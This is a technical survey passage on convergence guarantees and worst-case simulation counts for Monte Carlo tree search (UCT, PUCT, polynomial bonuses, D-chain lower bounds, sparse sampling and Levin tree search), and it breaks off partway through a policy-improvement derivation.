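UCT treats each node of the search tree as a bandit and each action at that node as an arm. An action's payout is the total reward of a simulation that passes through it. This payout depends on choices further down the tree, which change as the search updates its estimates. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), a paper on search with continuous actions, calls this drift in payouts a major challenge in analysing any form of MCTS.

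Suppose action a at the root leads to a state with two follow-ups, worth 1 and 0, and action b is always worth 0.7. Under best play, a is worth 1. After 10 visits, split evenly between the follow-ups, the average value returned from a is 0.5. After 100 visits, 90 of them to the better follow-up, the average is 0.9. But while the average is 0.5, a looks worse than b, so the search visits a less often and its average takes longer to rise. The values returned from a are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution, and the search at the root affects how fast they improve.

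### The gap in the proof for UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed in 2006 that UCT's estimate at the root converges to the optimal value and that the search eventually selects an optimal action. Their proof proceeds up the tree and uses the regret at each node (the reward lost by not always taking the best action). It requires large deviations of the regret from its mean to be exponentially rare.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, point out that the proof fails where it applies a lemma that holds only if certain random variables are conditionally independent. In the tree, they are not. Without the lemma, neither the exponential limit nor the induction that depends on that limit is proven.

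The exponential limit is probably false as well. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that it can fail for UCB even in an ordinary bandit, when the best arm sometimes gives a reward below the second-best arm's average. Suppose the best arm gives low rewards on its first m tries, which has probability p^m for some p below 1. UCB then stops choosing it, and because the bonus grows so slowly, returns to it only after a number of tries that is exponential in m. The probability of a large regret therefore falls only like a power of the total number of tries t. In 2011 Salomon and Audibert proved that no strategy can avoid this in general unless it knows t in advance.

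UCT can still find the best action in the long run. In a tree of fixed depth, the bonus of a neglected action grows without limit, so every action is tried infinitely often. At the lowest nodes, the averages then converge to the true means, the share of visits to inferior actions shrinks to zero, and each node's average approaches the value of its best action. The same argument then applies at each level up to the root. It also applies to PUCT if every prior is above zero. However, it gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the error after 800 simulations or any other finite number.

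### The theorem for a fixed search depth

To obtain a rate, Shah and colleagues changed the algorithm in two ways. Every simulation runs exactly H steps from the root before it uses V̂, and the exploration bonus grows like a power of the visit count instead of its logarithm. In state s the search selects the action a with the largest

average return of a + β_h^(1/ξ_h) · N(s)^(α_h/ξ_h) / N(s, a)^(1−η).

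N(s) and N(s, a) are the visit counts. The constants α_h, β_h and ξ_h depend on the level h, which runs from 1 for the actions at the root to H for the lowest actions, and η is a number from 1/2 up to but not including 1. The user chooses ξ_H and sets α_H = η(1 − η)ξ_H. The other levels follow from

ξ_h = α_(h+1) − 1 and α_h = η(1 − η)(α_(h+1) − 1).

Let V_n(s) be the average return of n simulations from the root s. If ξ_H is large enough to make α_1 greater than 2, then there are constants β_h for which

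|E[V_n(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γ^H ε_v + O(n^(η−1)).

The best rate comes from η = 1/2, which gives γ^H ε_v + O(n^(−1/2)). The first term is the error that would remain after an exhaustive search to depth H, so more simulations shrink only the second term.

The proof uses the following assumptions:

- The number of actions is finite, and γ is below 1.
- Rewards may be random, but they lie within fixed limits.
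- Transitions are deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- At every node, one action has a strictly higher score than all others when V̂ scores the states at depth H.

The paper also requires the states to be points in a bounded region, but this matters only for a separate theorem about training. The convergence theorem does not list a unique best action among its conditions, although its proof assumes one at every node. Board games often violate this assumption. On an empty Go board, symmetrical moves are equally good, and in a won position several moves may win. Such ties do not prevent convergence in the limit, because the tied actions have the same value, but the proof of the rate divides by the gap in value between the best action and the next, which is zero in a tie.

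The inequality applies to the expected estimate, averaged over many repetitions of the search. For a single search with η = 1/2, the proof gives a weaker guarantee that, for every z ≥ 1, the estimate is within γ^H ε_v + z/√n of V*(s) with probability at least 1 − 2β/z^ξ, where β and ξ are the constants at the root. The paper's formula for this guarantee is missing a factor of n in front of γ^H ε_v.

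### The induction up the tree

The proof starts at the leaves and shows at each level that the averages converge and that large deviations from their limits are rare. The steps below take η = 1/2 and write B = β^(1/ξ) for the constant in front of the bonus.

1. A leaf always returns the same number, V̂. The return of an action just above it is therefore an independent random reward plus a constant, and its average converges as in an ordinary bandit.
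2. Consider an action there whose score is Δ below the best. Its bonus after s tries is B·t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), which drops below Δ/2 once s exceeds 4B²√t/Δ². From then on the search rarely selects it. Of n visits to the node, an inferior action thus gets about 4B²√n/Δ² at most, plus a constant.
3. The share of visits that go to inferior actions therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and the node's average approaches the score of its best action. This score is (TV̂)(s), the result of applying the Bellman operator once.
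4. Large deviations of the node's average are also rare. Their probability falls like a power of their size, but the exponent is now ξ/4 − 1 instead of ξ.
5. The node's average now has the two properties that the argument required of the actions below it. The argument therefore applies again one level up, with new constants. After H levels it reaches the root, where the limit is (T^H V̂)(s), which differs from V*(s) by at most γ^H ε_v.

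A logarithmic bonus would not suffice for this proof because it suits exponentially rare deviations. Above the lowest level, only a weaker power-law bound on deviations is available.

### What the O hides

The constant in O(n^(−1/2)) depends on the size of the rewards, the number of actions K, the depth and the smallest gap Δ at any node. It can be large even for a tree of depth 1. With two actions, returns between −1 and 1, B = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the main term in the bound is 800/√n, which falls below 0.1 only after 64 million simulations.

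Depth makes this much worse. In the formulas of Shah and colleagues, the value of B for the next level up is at least 8RKB²/Δ², where R is the largest possible return, so it grows with the square of B at the level below. In the same example, B rises from 1 to 1,600 and then to about 4 billion, and R also grows towards the root. The condition α_1 > 2 also requires the exponent ξ_H to roughly quadruple with each extra level, and to exceed 2,388 at depth 5.

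The proof requires constants of this size, but a search may work without them. The paper's experiments used random tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.8, searched to depths 7 and 10, with the same constant C in front of the bonus at every level. The average estimate over 25 searches approached the result of exact value iteration. A small C led to more variation between searches, a large C slowed convergence, and C = 1 worked well. These results support the form of the bonus, but the theorem guarantees the 1/√n rate only for constants that meet its conditions, so the fact that C = 1 worked well in experiments does not establish that guarantee.

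### Three exploration bonuses

The table compares the bonuses for an action tried s times at a node visited t = 1,000,000 times. All constants are 1, and the AlphaGo Zero formula leaves out the prior.

| Rule | Bonus | After 100 tries | After 100,000 tries | Tries until the bonus falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | √(log t / s) | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1,400 |
| Shah and colleagues | t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) | 3.2 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
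| AlphaGo Zero | t^(1/2)/s | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Of the three rules, UCT reduces its visits to inferior actions soonest. Under the other two, AlphaGo Zero's and Shah and colleagues', the number of such visits grows with √t. Shah and colleagues point out this likeness, calling AlphaGo Zero's bonus "qualitatively similar" to theirs.

Their theorem nevertheless does not cover PUCT. PUCT's bonus falls like 1/s, which would require 1 − η to be 1, but the theorem requires it to be at most 1/2. The theorem also allows the constant β to be larger than necessary but not smaller, whereas a prior of 0.001 makes PUCT's bonus a thousand times smaller than a prior of 1 would. AlphaZero's leaves also lie at many different depths, so no single H describes the search.

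The theorem therefore applies to an AlphaZero-style system only with a different selection rule and a fixed search depth. The modified system may play worse because it no longer uses the prior to guide its search and runs more simulations on inferior moves.

### From the root estimate to the chosen action

The theorem limits the error of the root value, but the loss bound needs a limit on ε_s. Let Q_H(s, a) be the score of action a under exhaustive search to depth H, with V̂ scoring the end states. Suppose that the search's estimate for every root action is within e of Q_H(s, a), and that the program picks the action b with the highest estimate. If a is the action with the highest Q_H, then

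Q_H(s, b) ≥ estimate of b − e ≥ estimate of a − e ≥ Q_H(s, a) − 2e.

Hence ε_s is at most 2e, and if this holds in every state,

loss ≤ (2γ^H ε_v + 2e)/(1 − γ).

An accurate root estimate does not ensure a small e. If an action has had 1 per cent of the visits, an error of 1 in its estimate changes the root average by only 0.01. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, state the two goals separately and prove their convergence rate for the root value. They also prove that the estimate for each action converges, but at a rate that depends on how often the search has tried that action. An inferior action may get only about √n of the n visits. If the error after s visits is of order 1/√s, then after 10,000 simulations such an action has about 100 visits and an error of order 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the root.

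Underestimating an inferior action only makes the right choice easier. If rewards and transitions are deterministic and there is no opponent, an average return cannot exceed Q_H(s, a), because no simulation can return more than the best plan that starts with a. Then only the best action's estimate matters, and ε_s is at most e.

If the estimates are within e only with high probability, the bound on the loss must also include the effect of the failures. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and V̂ lies between 0 and 100, so that a bad choice can fall short of the best one by up to 100. If the estimates at each decision have a 0.001 probability of not all being within e, the failures add at most 0.1 to the expected shortfall of each decision, and therefore at most 10 to the bound on the loss.

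### Choosing by visit counts

AlphaZero chooses by visits, and for this the root theorem is more useful than it first appears. Suppose a program uses the selection rule of Shah and colleagues and then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. This corresponds to a temperature of τ = 1. A simulation that begins with action a has an expected return of at most Q_H(s, a). The expected root average is therefore no higher than the expected Q_H of the action that the program picks. If the expected root average is within c/√n of the best Q_H, the expected shortfall of the chosen action is also at most c/√n. The proof of the theorem supplies exactly this, because it first compares the root average with T^H V̂ and only then with V*. Hence

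loss ≤ (2γ^H ε_v + c/√n)/(1 − γ),

if c is large enough for every state.

The bound is weaker for a program that plays the most visited action. With K legal actions, that action has at least 1/K of the visits, so its expected shortfall is at most K times the average, or Kc/√n. In Go, K is about 250, although the actual shortfall may be much smaller than this bound.

The number of simulations needed depends mostly on c. To reduce ε_s to 0.05, a program that chooses actions in proportion to their visits needs n = 400c² simulations, which is 400 if c is 1 and 4 million if c is 100. Because c grows with depth, increasing H to reduce the value error may require far more simulations. c also grows as the smallest gap in the tree shrinks. In a task with many states, some trees may have gaps arbitrarily close to zero, and then the theorem doesn't give a single c that holds for all of them.

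### Sparse sampling

Sparse sampling, an older method that Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 2002, bounds ε_s with a much simpler proof. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first algorithm with a finite-time guarantee for planning from the current state.

For each action at a state, the program samples C next states from a simulator. It repeats this at each sampled state until it reaches depth H, where it uses a learned value or zero. Then, working back from depth H to the starting state, it averages over the C samples for each action and takes the maximum over the actions.

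The number of samples is fixed in advance, so earlier results do not influence where the program looks next, and the values do not drift. If every average over C samples is within λ of the value it estimates, the error e_H of a root action satisfies e_H ≤ γ(λ + e_(H−1)). Summing over the levels gives e_H ≤ γλ/(1 − γ). This holds for all root actions, even those that look bad, so ε_s is at most 2γλ/(1 − γ). The probability that some average is off by more than λ shrinks exponentially as C grows.

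The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. But with A actions, the tree has (AC)^H leaves. Two actions and C = 10 give 3.2 million leaves at depth 5 and about 10^13 at depth 10. If transitions are deterministic, one sample per action is enough, and the method becomes exhaustive search.

Using the constants from a proof can increase the computation further. Shazman and colleagues extend sparse sampling to a simulator whose transition probabilities may be wrong by up to ρ in total variation distance, and give explicit formulas for the depth H and the number of samples per action C. For γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, ρ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formulas give a depth of 11 and about 62 million samples per action, so the tree would have about 10^89 leaves. Without model error the tree would be smaller,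 but it would still grow exponentially with depth.

MCTS can search deeper than sparse sampling in practice because it does not examine every action equally often. For the same reason, its analysis requires assumptions about the gaps between action values, which the analysis of sparse sampling does not.

### Chance events

In 2019 Shah and colleagues left random transitions to future work. An appendix to the 2022 version covers them, assuming that every possible next state has at least a fixed probability φ. An action then has at most 1/φ possible successors. The search estimates the action's value as the mean of its successors' averages, weighted by how often each successor has occurred. The error still shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, and only the constants change. Dam and colleagues object that the appendix relies on a high-level reduction and does not state the stochastic algorithm explicitly.

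*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate proof for random transitions with fixed probabilities. The proof splits each step into the choice of an action and the random choice of a next state, and shows that the limits on large deviations still hold after both. On FrozenLake, a small grid task with slippery ice, the error and its variation across 10 random seeds both fell as the number of simulations increased.

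A user who can estimate the smallest action gap can calculate the exploration constants, and then a number of simulations sufficient for a near-optimal result with a chosen probability. However, computing this gap exactly requires the action values that the search is supposed to find, and overestimating it would make the calculated number of simulations too low.

### Power means and continuous actions

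Backing up averages tends to underrate a node, and backing up maxima tends to overrate it. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed a compromise, the power mean:

V(s) = [ Σ (N(s, a)/N(s)) · Q(s, a)^p ]^(1/p), summing over actions a.

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, and it approaches the maximum as p grows. If one action has 80 visits and an average of 0.9, and another has 20 visits and an average of 0.4, the ordinary average is 0.80. The power mean is 0.82 for p = 2 and 0.88 for p = 10. The formula requires nonnegative values, so a program with values between −1 and 1 has to shift them first.

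The original analysis of the power mean had the same flaw as the UCT analysis. The 2024 paper by Dam and colleagues replaced it with a proof for a polynomial bonus and random transitions. The root error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does with ordinary averages, so any advantage of the power mean must come from the constants. The argument above about choosing by visits does not carry over directly, because for p above 1 the root estimate is not an average of simulated returns.

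With continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, a program cannot try every action even once. *POLY-HOOT* therefore divides the range of actions into ever smaller regions and searches the promising ones more finely. Its guarantee assumes deterministic transitions. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends the approach to random transitions and power means. The root error shrinks like n^(−ζ), where ζ is below 1/2 and depends on the depth and the settings. The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly near the best action, because otherwise the search could miss a narrow peak between the sampled actions.

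The experiments give mixed support for the power mean itself. On a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions, the best power-mean version scored −44.1, *POLY-HOOT* with ordinary averages scored −44.4, and UCT on a fixed grid of actions scored −137.0. Nearly all of the improvement over UCT therefore occurred without the power mean. In a noisy version of the Mountain Car task, however, the power-mean method scored 27.3 and the others scored about zero.

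*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) computes values under the worst transitions and rewards within a set distance of the simulator's, and still obtains a root error of order 1/√n. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for a search that accounts for risk as well as average return. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) extends the polynomial bonus to tasks in which the program cannot observe the state directly. Its theorem for discrete tasks requires every possible observation to have at least a fixed minimum probability, much like the condition on next states in the appendix by Shah and colleagues.

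These extensions use polynomial bonuses without a learned prior, so none of them provides a bound on ε_s for a program that selects moves by PUCT.

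## How many simulations the worst case takes

On some small trees, UCT and AlphaZero's rule need more simulations than any computer could run, while exhaustive search needs about a million steps. A useful bound on the search error ε_s therefore requires an assumption about the tree or the network.

### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced the standard example, the D-chain. The program makes up to D decisions, and at each one it can leave the chain or continue. If it leaves after continuing d times, it gets a reward of 1 − (d + 1)/D. With D = 20, leaving at once gives 0.95, leaving one step later gives 0.90, and leaving at the last decision gives 0. Continuing all 20 times gives 1, the highest reward.

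The best first action is therefore to continue. But until the search reaches the end of the chain, everything it finds favors leaving, and each exit is worse than the one before.

A program that records finished states and never revisits them would solve this task quickly. To prevent this, we can make each exit lead to a large subtree whose leaves all have the same reward. The whole tree is then a full binary tree, and breadth-first search, which examines it level by level, finds the reward of 1 after about 2^D steps.

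### From the selection rule to a double exponential

Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected the original proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. They assume that the prior gives each action probability 1/2, so the bonus for an action is c√(visits to the state)/(1 + visits to the action), where c is half PUCT's constant. They also assume that Q is the average of the rewards that simulations have reached, and that the search breaks ties in favour of leaving.

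Let m_d be the number of simulations that have passed through the chain state at depth d, so m_0 is the total. Let m′_d be the number that left the chain at depth d − 1. Let X_d and X′_d be the average returns of these two groups. Consider the first simulation to reach the reward of 1.

1. This simulation continues at every chain state. At depth d − 1, continuing must therefore have scored at least as high as leaving:
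X_d + c√m_(d−1)/(m_d + 1) ≥ X′_d + c√m_(d−1)/(m′_d + 1).
2. Leaving at depth d − 1 always returns 1 − d/D. Continuing has returned at most 1 − (d + 1)/D on average, because that is the best exit further down. The bonus for continuing must make up the difference of at least 1/D:
c√m_(d−1)/(m_d + 1) ≥ 1/D.
3. Solving for m_(d−1) gives
m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d/(cD))².
4. Continuing had the lower average, so it needed at least as large a bonus and had no more visits than leaving. Hence m_(d−1) ≥ 2m_d. The last chain state has had 2 visits by then, which gives m_d ≥ 2^(D−d).
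5. Near the end of the chain the counts are small, and the doubling in line 4 gives the stronger bound. Once m_d reaches 2(cD)², the squaring in line 3 takes over. This happens at depth k = ⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋ at the latest, and squaring over the remaining k levels gives
m_0 ≥ 2^(2^k).

In the worst case, the number of simulations is doubly exponential in D, because in n visits to a state, PUCT tries an action that looks 1/D worse only about cD√n times. If a state needs m visits, the state above it needs about (m/(cD))², and the number is squared in the same way at each higher level.

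Coquelin and Munos analysed UCT and a variant, polynomial UCT, whose bonus is t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) for an action tried s times at a state visited t times. For polynomial UCT, they began applying the squaring step at the end of the chain, where the count is only 2. They added the exponents in the denominator as 1 + 2 + 3 + …, but repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With the correct exponents, their bound falls below 1, so their figure of 10^156,837 simulations for D = 20 is unsupported. Starting with the doubling step instead repairs the proof.

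UCT's logarithmic bonus is worse still. It gives m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d/(2D²)), so each level adds an exponential instead of a square.

### The examples recomputed

The numerical examples in the 2024 paper do not follow from its formulas. For AlphaZero's rule with D = 20 and c = 2, log₂(cD) is 5.32, so k is 8 and the bound is 2^256. The paper prints 2^2048, which results from using a natural logarithm instead of base 2. The same error explains the figure for polynomial UCT but not the one for UCT, where the formula gives one exponential, a natural logarithm would give four, and the printed figure corresponds to two.

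The formulas also lose precision by rounding k down. Applying the inequalities level by level, and taking the larger result each time, gives stronger bounds:

| Search | D | Printed | Formula | Level by level | Breadth-first, 2^D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's rule, c = 2 | 20 | 2^2048 | 2^256 ≈ 10^77 | 5 × 10^107 | 1 million |
| Polynomial UCT | 25 | 2^1024 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 3 × 10^12 | 34 million |
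| UCT | 16 | e^(e^25) | e^32 ≈ 8 × 10^13 | 10^7,537 | 65,536 |

For polynomial UCT, the formula at D = 25 gives fewer steps than breadth-first search, so the printed example would prove nothing if computed correctly. The level-by-level bound is still more than 80,000 times the number of steps breadth-first search takes. At D = 30, the bound is about 5 × 10^111.

### How much the program loses

A program that leaves the 20-step chain at once gets 0.95 instead of 1, so the search error in this example is only 0.05. Halving the rewards at all the exits raises the error to 0.525, and by the same argument the search still requires about 10^30 simulations with c = 2.

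A single misleading reward can make AlphaZero's rule slower than breadth-first search. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) consider a binary tree in which one action at the root returns a small reward α and the other leads to a reward of 1 at depth d, with no rewards on the way. With an equal prior and c = 1, AlphaZero's rule needs at least about (α2^(d−1))² simulations to reach the larger reward. For α = 0.1 and d = 20, this is 2.7 billion simulations, compared with at most 2.1 million steps for breadth-first search. A program that took the small reward instead would lose 0.9.

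### Why this is compatible with a proved rate

The lower bound for polynomial UCT is consistent with the 1/√n rate that Shah and colleagues proved for a bonus of the same form, because the constant in front of 1/√n may depend on the tree.

The D-chain shows how large this constant can be. We ignore discounting and suppose that the error is at most C/√n. Until polynomial UCT finds the reward of 1, its average at the root is at most 1 − 1/D, so the error is at least 1/D. If the search takes N simulations to find the reward, C must be at least √N/D. This lower bound is about 67,000 for D = 25 and more than 10^54 for D = 30.

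These figures assume a factor of 1 in front of the bonus. The theorem requires larger factors, which delay the squaring. At D = 30, a factor above about 3.6 prevents it, and for AlphaZero's rule at D = 20, c has to be above about 26 to do so. The lower bound then falls to roughly 2^D simulations, about as many as breadth-first search needs. However, a longer chain needs a larger factor, and a large factor makes the search spend many simulations on inferior actions in all other trees.

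### What a better network would change

The lower bound assumes a network that contributes nothing: its prior is equal and its values do not help. Suppose instead that the prior gives continuing a probability P at every chain state, and that the search still tries leaving once at each state. With PUCT's full constant c_puct, the two inequalities become

m_(d−1) + 1 ≥ (m_d + 1)/P and m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d/(c_puct · P · D))².

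Under the first inequality, the counts grow by a factor of 1/P instead of doubling. For D = 20 and c_puct = 4, they never become large enough for squaring if P is above about 0.65. With P = 0.9, the bound is 8 simulations, fewer than the 20 needed by any search that adds one state per simulation. The true number may be higher, but the argument for a double exponential no longer applies. With P = 0.1, the bound rises above 10^156,000.

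A good prior at only the first few states does not make the bound small. If P is 0.9 at the first five states and 0.5 at the others, the bound is still about 10^92. The counts are already in the millions by the time they reach the first five states, and raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 there less than doubles the bonus. If P is instead 0.9 at the last fifteen states and 0.5 at the first five, the bound is about 150. Raising the prior at only the first states would solve the problem only if the prior were so close to 1 that the search never tried leaving.

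Accurate values at the first few states help little either, because MCTS evaluates each state only once. Suppose V̂ correctly assigns a value of 1 to each of the first k states after the root. Each state adds a single 1 to the average return for continuing, and all other returns are at most 0.90 until the search finds the end. The average stays above 0.95, the reward for leaving, only while continuing has had fewer than 2k visits, which is fewer than ten when k = 5.

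The action gap at the root is 0.05, so one step of exhaustive lookahead chooses correctly if all of V̂'s errors are below 0.025. The D-chain is therefore a danger when the network undervalues a whole line of play, such as a long sacrifice in chess whose benefit appears only at the end.

### Game trees in which UCT does well

Worst-case bounds do not explain why UCT succeeded in Go even before it was combined with neural networks. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied artificial game trees in which one player can force a win by moving correctly at a few critical positions, and the result is random after a mistake at any of them. They measured how long UCT took to raise its value for the root to 0.7 and keep it there, where 1 is a certain win.

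In binary trees of depth 24 with critical positions at depths d₁ and d₂, the number of simulations closely followed

a · C^(d₁/2) + b · 2^(d₁/2) · C^((d₂−d₁)/2), with C ≈ 2.37 and small constants a and b.

The search first solves the upper part of the tree and then the parts below it, so the total is the sum of the simulations each stage needs. For critical depths of 12 and 20, with a = b = 1, the formula gives about 2,200 simulations, while a full binary tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with depth because the opponent can keep switching to replies that the search has not yet refuted. Without an opponent, only the number of critical decisions matters, since the program can settle on one of several equally good paths between them.

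Both features make these trees much easier than the D-chain, where every decision is critical and the exits mislead the search at every level. In a second experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues made a losing move look better than the winning one. When the winning plan was short and the opponent's refutation of the losing move was deep, UCT needed 560 simulations if its first samples favoured the right move and 3,800 if they did not.

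Averaging makes a low value estimate slow to recover. If a state has an average of v after i visits, and every later visit returns 1, the average reaches a target τ only after another i(τ − v)/(1 − τ) visits. A state with an average of 0 after 1,000 visits needs about 2,333 consecutive returns of 1 to reach 0.7.

Real games can contain such misleading moves. In 26 of 50 grandmaster chess games, the researchers found a position where searches to depths 2 and 8 disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. UCT with a conventional chess evaluation and 50,000 simulations per move was only about as strong as exhaustive search to depth 2. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess with a learned prior and learned values, so these results do not carry over to it directly, but its strength does not rule out positions like the D-chain.

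### Safer exploration

One remedy is to explore more near the root, where averages take longest to settle. Coquelin and Munos proposed a version of UCT whose bonus grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and proved that with high probability its total shortfall over n simulations is at most of order (1 + √2)^D · √n, up to a logarithmic factor. For D = 20, bringing the average shortfall per simulation below 0.05 takes on the order of 10^20 simulations, which is far fewer than 10^107. Breadth-first search needs far fewer still, partly because it doesn't handle random rewards, as this method does.

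However, this search wastes simulations on easy trees. If one half of the tree contains only zeros and the other only ones, it still divides its simulations almost evenly between them for a time exponential in D. The same paper therefore proposes another algorithm, BAST, which can discard a poor branch early if the user knows how much the leaves below a good state can differ in value. This knowledge would save little in the D-chain, because the leaves below every chain state include both a reward of 0 and a reward of 1.

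MENTS, an MCTS variant, adds a bonus for the randomness of its choices, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) reports that MENTS quickly finds the final reward in a 10-step chain, where UCT recommends leaving at once. But if the final reward is 1/2 instead of 1, leaving at once for 0.9 is optimal, yet MENTS at a temperature of 1 continues. The bonus raises the value of continuing to about 2.7, mainly because there are many exits ahead. Lowering the temperature corrects this, but MENTS then explores too little to solve the original chain.

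### Best-first search with a known value error

A search in the style of A*, a classic pathfinding algorithm, can avoid most of the tree if transitions are deterministic, there is no opponent, and the user knows a bound ε_v on how far V̂ is from V* in any state. The program scores each state by the rewards on the path to it plus the discounted value of V̂ + ε_v, and always expands the state with the highest score.

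These scores never underestimate a path's value, so the next state on an optimal path always scores at least V* of the root. A state whose best continuation falls more than 2ε_v short of the optimum scores less than V* of the root, so the search never expands it. On the 20-step chain with ε_v below 0.025, the search expands only the chain. With ε_v = 0.2, it may also have to search the subtrees behind the first eight exits, and the number of search steps can again be exponential in the depth.

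The program has to know ε_v in advance. If the user sets it too low, the search may discard the optimal path.

### Levin tree search

A guarantee can also rest on the prior alone. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search for deterministic tasks in which one agent has to reach a goal. Let π(s) be the product of the prior probabilities along the path to a state s at depth d. The program always expands the state with the lowest cost (d + 1)/π(s), and it finds a goal at depth d* with path probability π* after at most

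(d* + 1)/π*

expansions.

To prove the bound, let B be the cost of the goal. When the search reaches the goal, every leaf s of the search tree has a cost of at most B, so the path to s contains at most B · π(s) states. Every state in the tree lies on the path to some leaf, so the number of states is at most B times the sum of the leaf probabilities. Each state divides its probability among its successors, so that sum is at most 1 and the tree contains at most B states.

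The cost must include depth as well as probability. A search that always expands the most probable state can follow an infinite path of forced moves, whose probability never falls, and never reach the goal.

The table below compares the lower bound for AlphaZero's rule with the upper bound for Levin tree search on the 20-step chain with c_puct = 4. P is the prior probability of continuing at each chain state, and a reward of 1 counts as the goal.

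| P | AlphaZero's rule needs at least | Levin tree search needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^156,000 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10^107 | 22 million |
| 0.7 | 1,250 | 26,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 173 |

A poor prior also slows Levin tree search, but the number of expansions grows only in proportion to 1/π*. No algorithm that uses only the prior can do much better in the worst case. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) proves that for any search and any prior, there are trees in which the search needs almost as many expansions as the upper bound allows.

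If many paths reach the goal, random sampling from the prior can be faster than Levin tree search. Suppose a task has 1,000 solutions at depth 20, each with a probability of one in a million. The bound for Levin tree search is 21 million expansions. Sampling paths of length 20 until one succeeds takes 20,000 expansions on average, because the probabilities of the solutions add up to one in 1,000. If the depth is unknown, the 2018 paper's sampling method, LubyTS, has a bound of about 400,000 expansions.

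These guarantees concern finding a goal and do not bound the policy's loss. In a task with graded rewards, the user has to choose a target return and treat any plan that reaches it as a solution. The search then finds such a plan if one exists, but does not look for a better one. It also cannot handle an opponent, so the bound does not apply to Go or chess.

### Adding a heuristic and subtasks

Orseau and Lelis added a value estimate to Levin tree search. Their policy-guided heuristic search multiplies each state's cost by a factor η of at least 1, which is large for states that seem far from a goal. If η never makes the cost fall along a path, the bound becomes

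(d* + 1)/π* · η* · Σ π(s)/η(s), summing over the leaves s of the search tree,

where η* is the factor at the goal. A good heuristic gives most leaves a larger factor than the goal, which reduces the bound. With an equal prior and a goal at depth 20, a perfect heuristic reduces it from 22 million expansions to 21. A heuristic that penalizes the right path increases it.

This method did well on all three test problems: a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a puzzle from the video game *The Witness*. PUCT and each of the other methods tested did poorly on at least one of them. Another practical disadvantage of PUCT is that its scores change with every simulation, so it has to start again from the root each time, whereas a best-first search keeps its candidates in a sorted queue.

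In 2024 Orseau and colleagues presented √LTS, which in effect starts a Levin tree search at every state and divides the effort among these searches by weights. On the D-chain, with an equal prior and the rewards as weights, it needs at most (D + 1)2^D steps. If the solution lies below the exit halfway along a 20-step chain, the reward there helps the search and lowers the bound to about 43,000 steps. They caution against concluding from such examples that √LTS is better than MCTS for tasks with rewards in general, especially those with chance events or opponents.

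They left open where the weights should come from. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, derive the weights from clusters of connected states, from a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, or from both. Their programs needed less search during training than earlier methods on the domains tested, and scaled to complex tasks where methods that generate explicit subgoals failed. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the original Levin bound to language models, where each action is a step of reasoning and the number of model queries is limited.

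## Making sure search does not play worse than the network alone

The loss bounds limit how far the program can fall short of optimal play. A weaker guarantee is that search plays at least as well as the network alone, meaning V^π(s) ≥ V^p(s) in every state s, where π is the policy the search produces and p is the prior used as a policy.

### The policy improvement theorem

Let Q^p(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following p afterwards. According to the policy improvement theorem, if

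Σ π(a|s) Q^p(s, a) ≥ V^p(s) in every state s, summing over actions a,

then V^π(s) ≥ V^p(s) in every state. The condition concerns a single step: taking one action from π and then returning to p must be at least as good as following p from the start. Choosing the action with the highest Q^p satisfies it, because a maximum is never below an average.

To prove the theorem, suppose a program follows π for k steps and p from then on. For k = 1, its value is at least V^p by the condition. Increasing k by one replaces a single action of p with an action of π, in whatever state the program has reached, and by the condition this does not lower the value. The value therefore never falls as k grows. Rewards after step k are multiplied by at most γ^k, so the value approaches V^π, which must then be at least V^p.

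### The cost of approximate action values

A search has only estimates q(s, a) of these action values. Suppose every estimate is within e of Q^p(s, a), and π is at least as good as p according to the estimates, so that Σ π q ≥ Σ p q in every state. Then

Σ π Q^p ≥ Σ π q − e ≥ Σ p q − e ≥ V^p − 2e.

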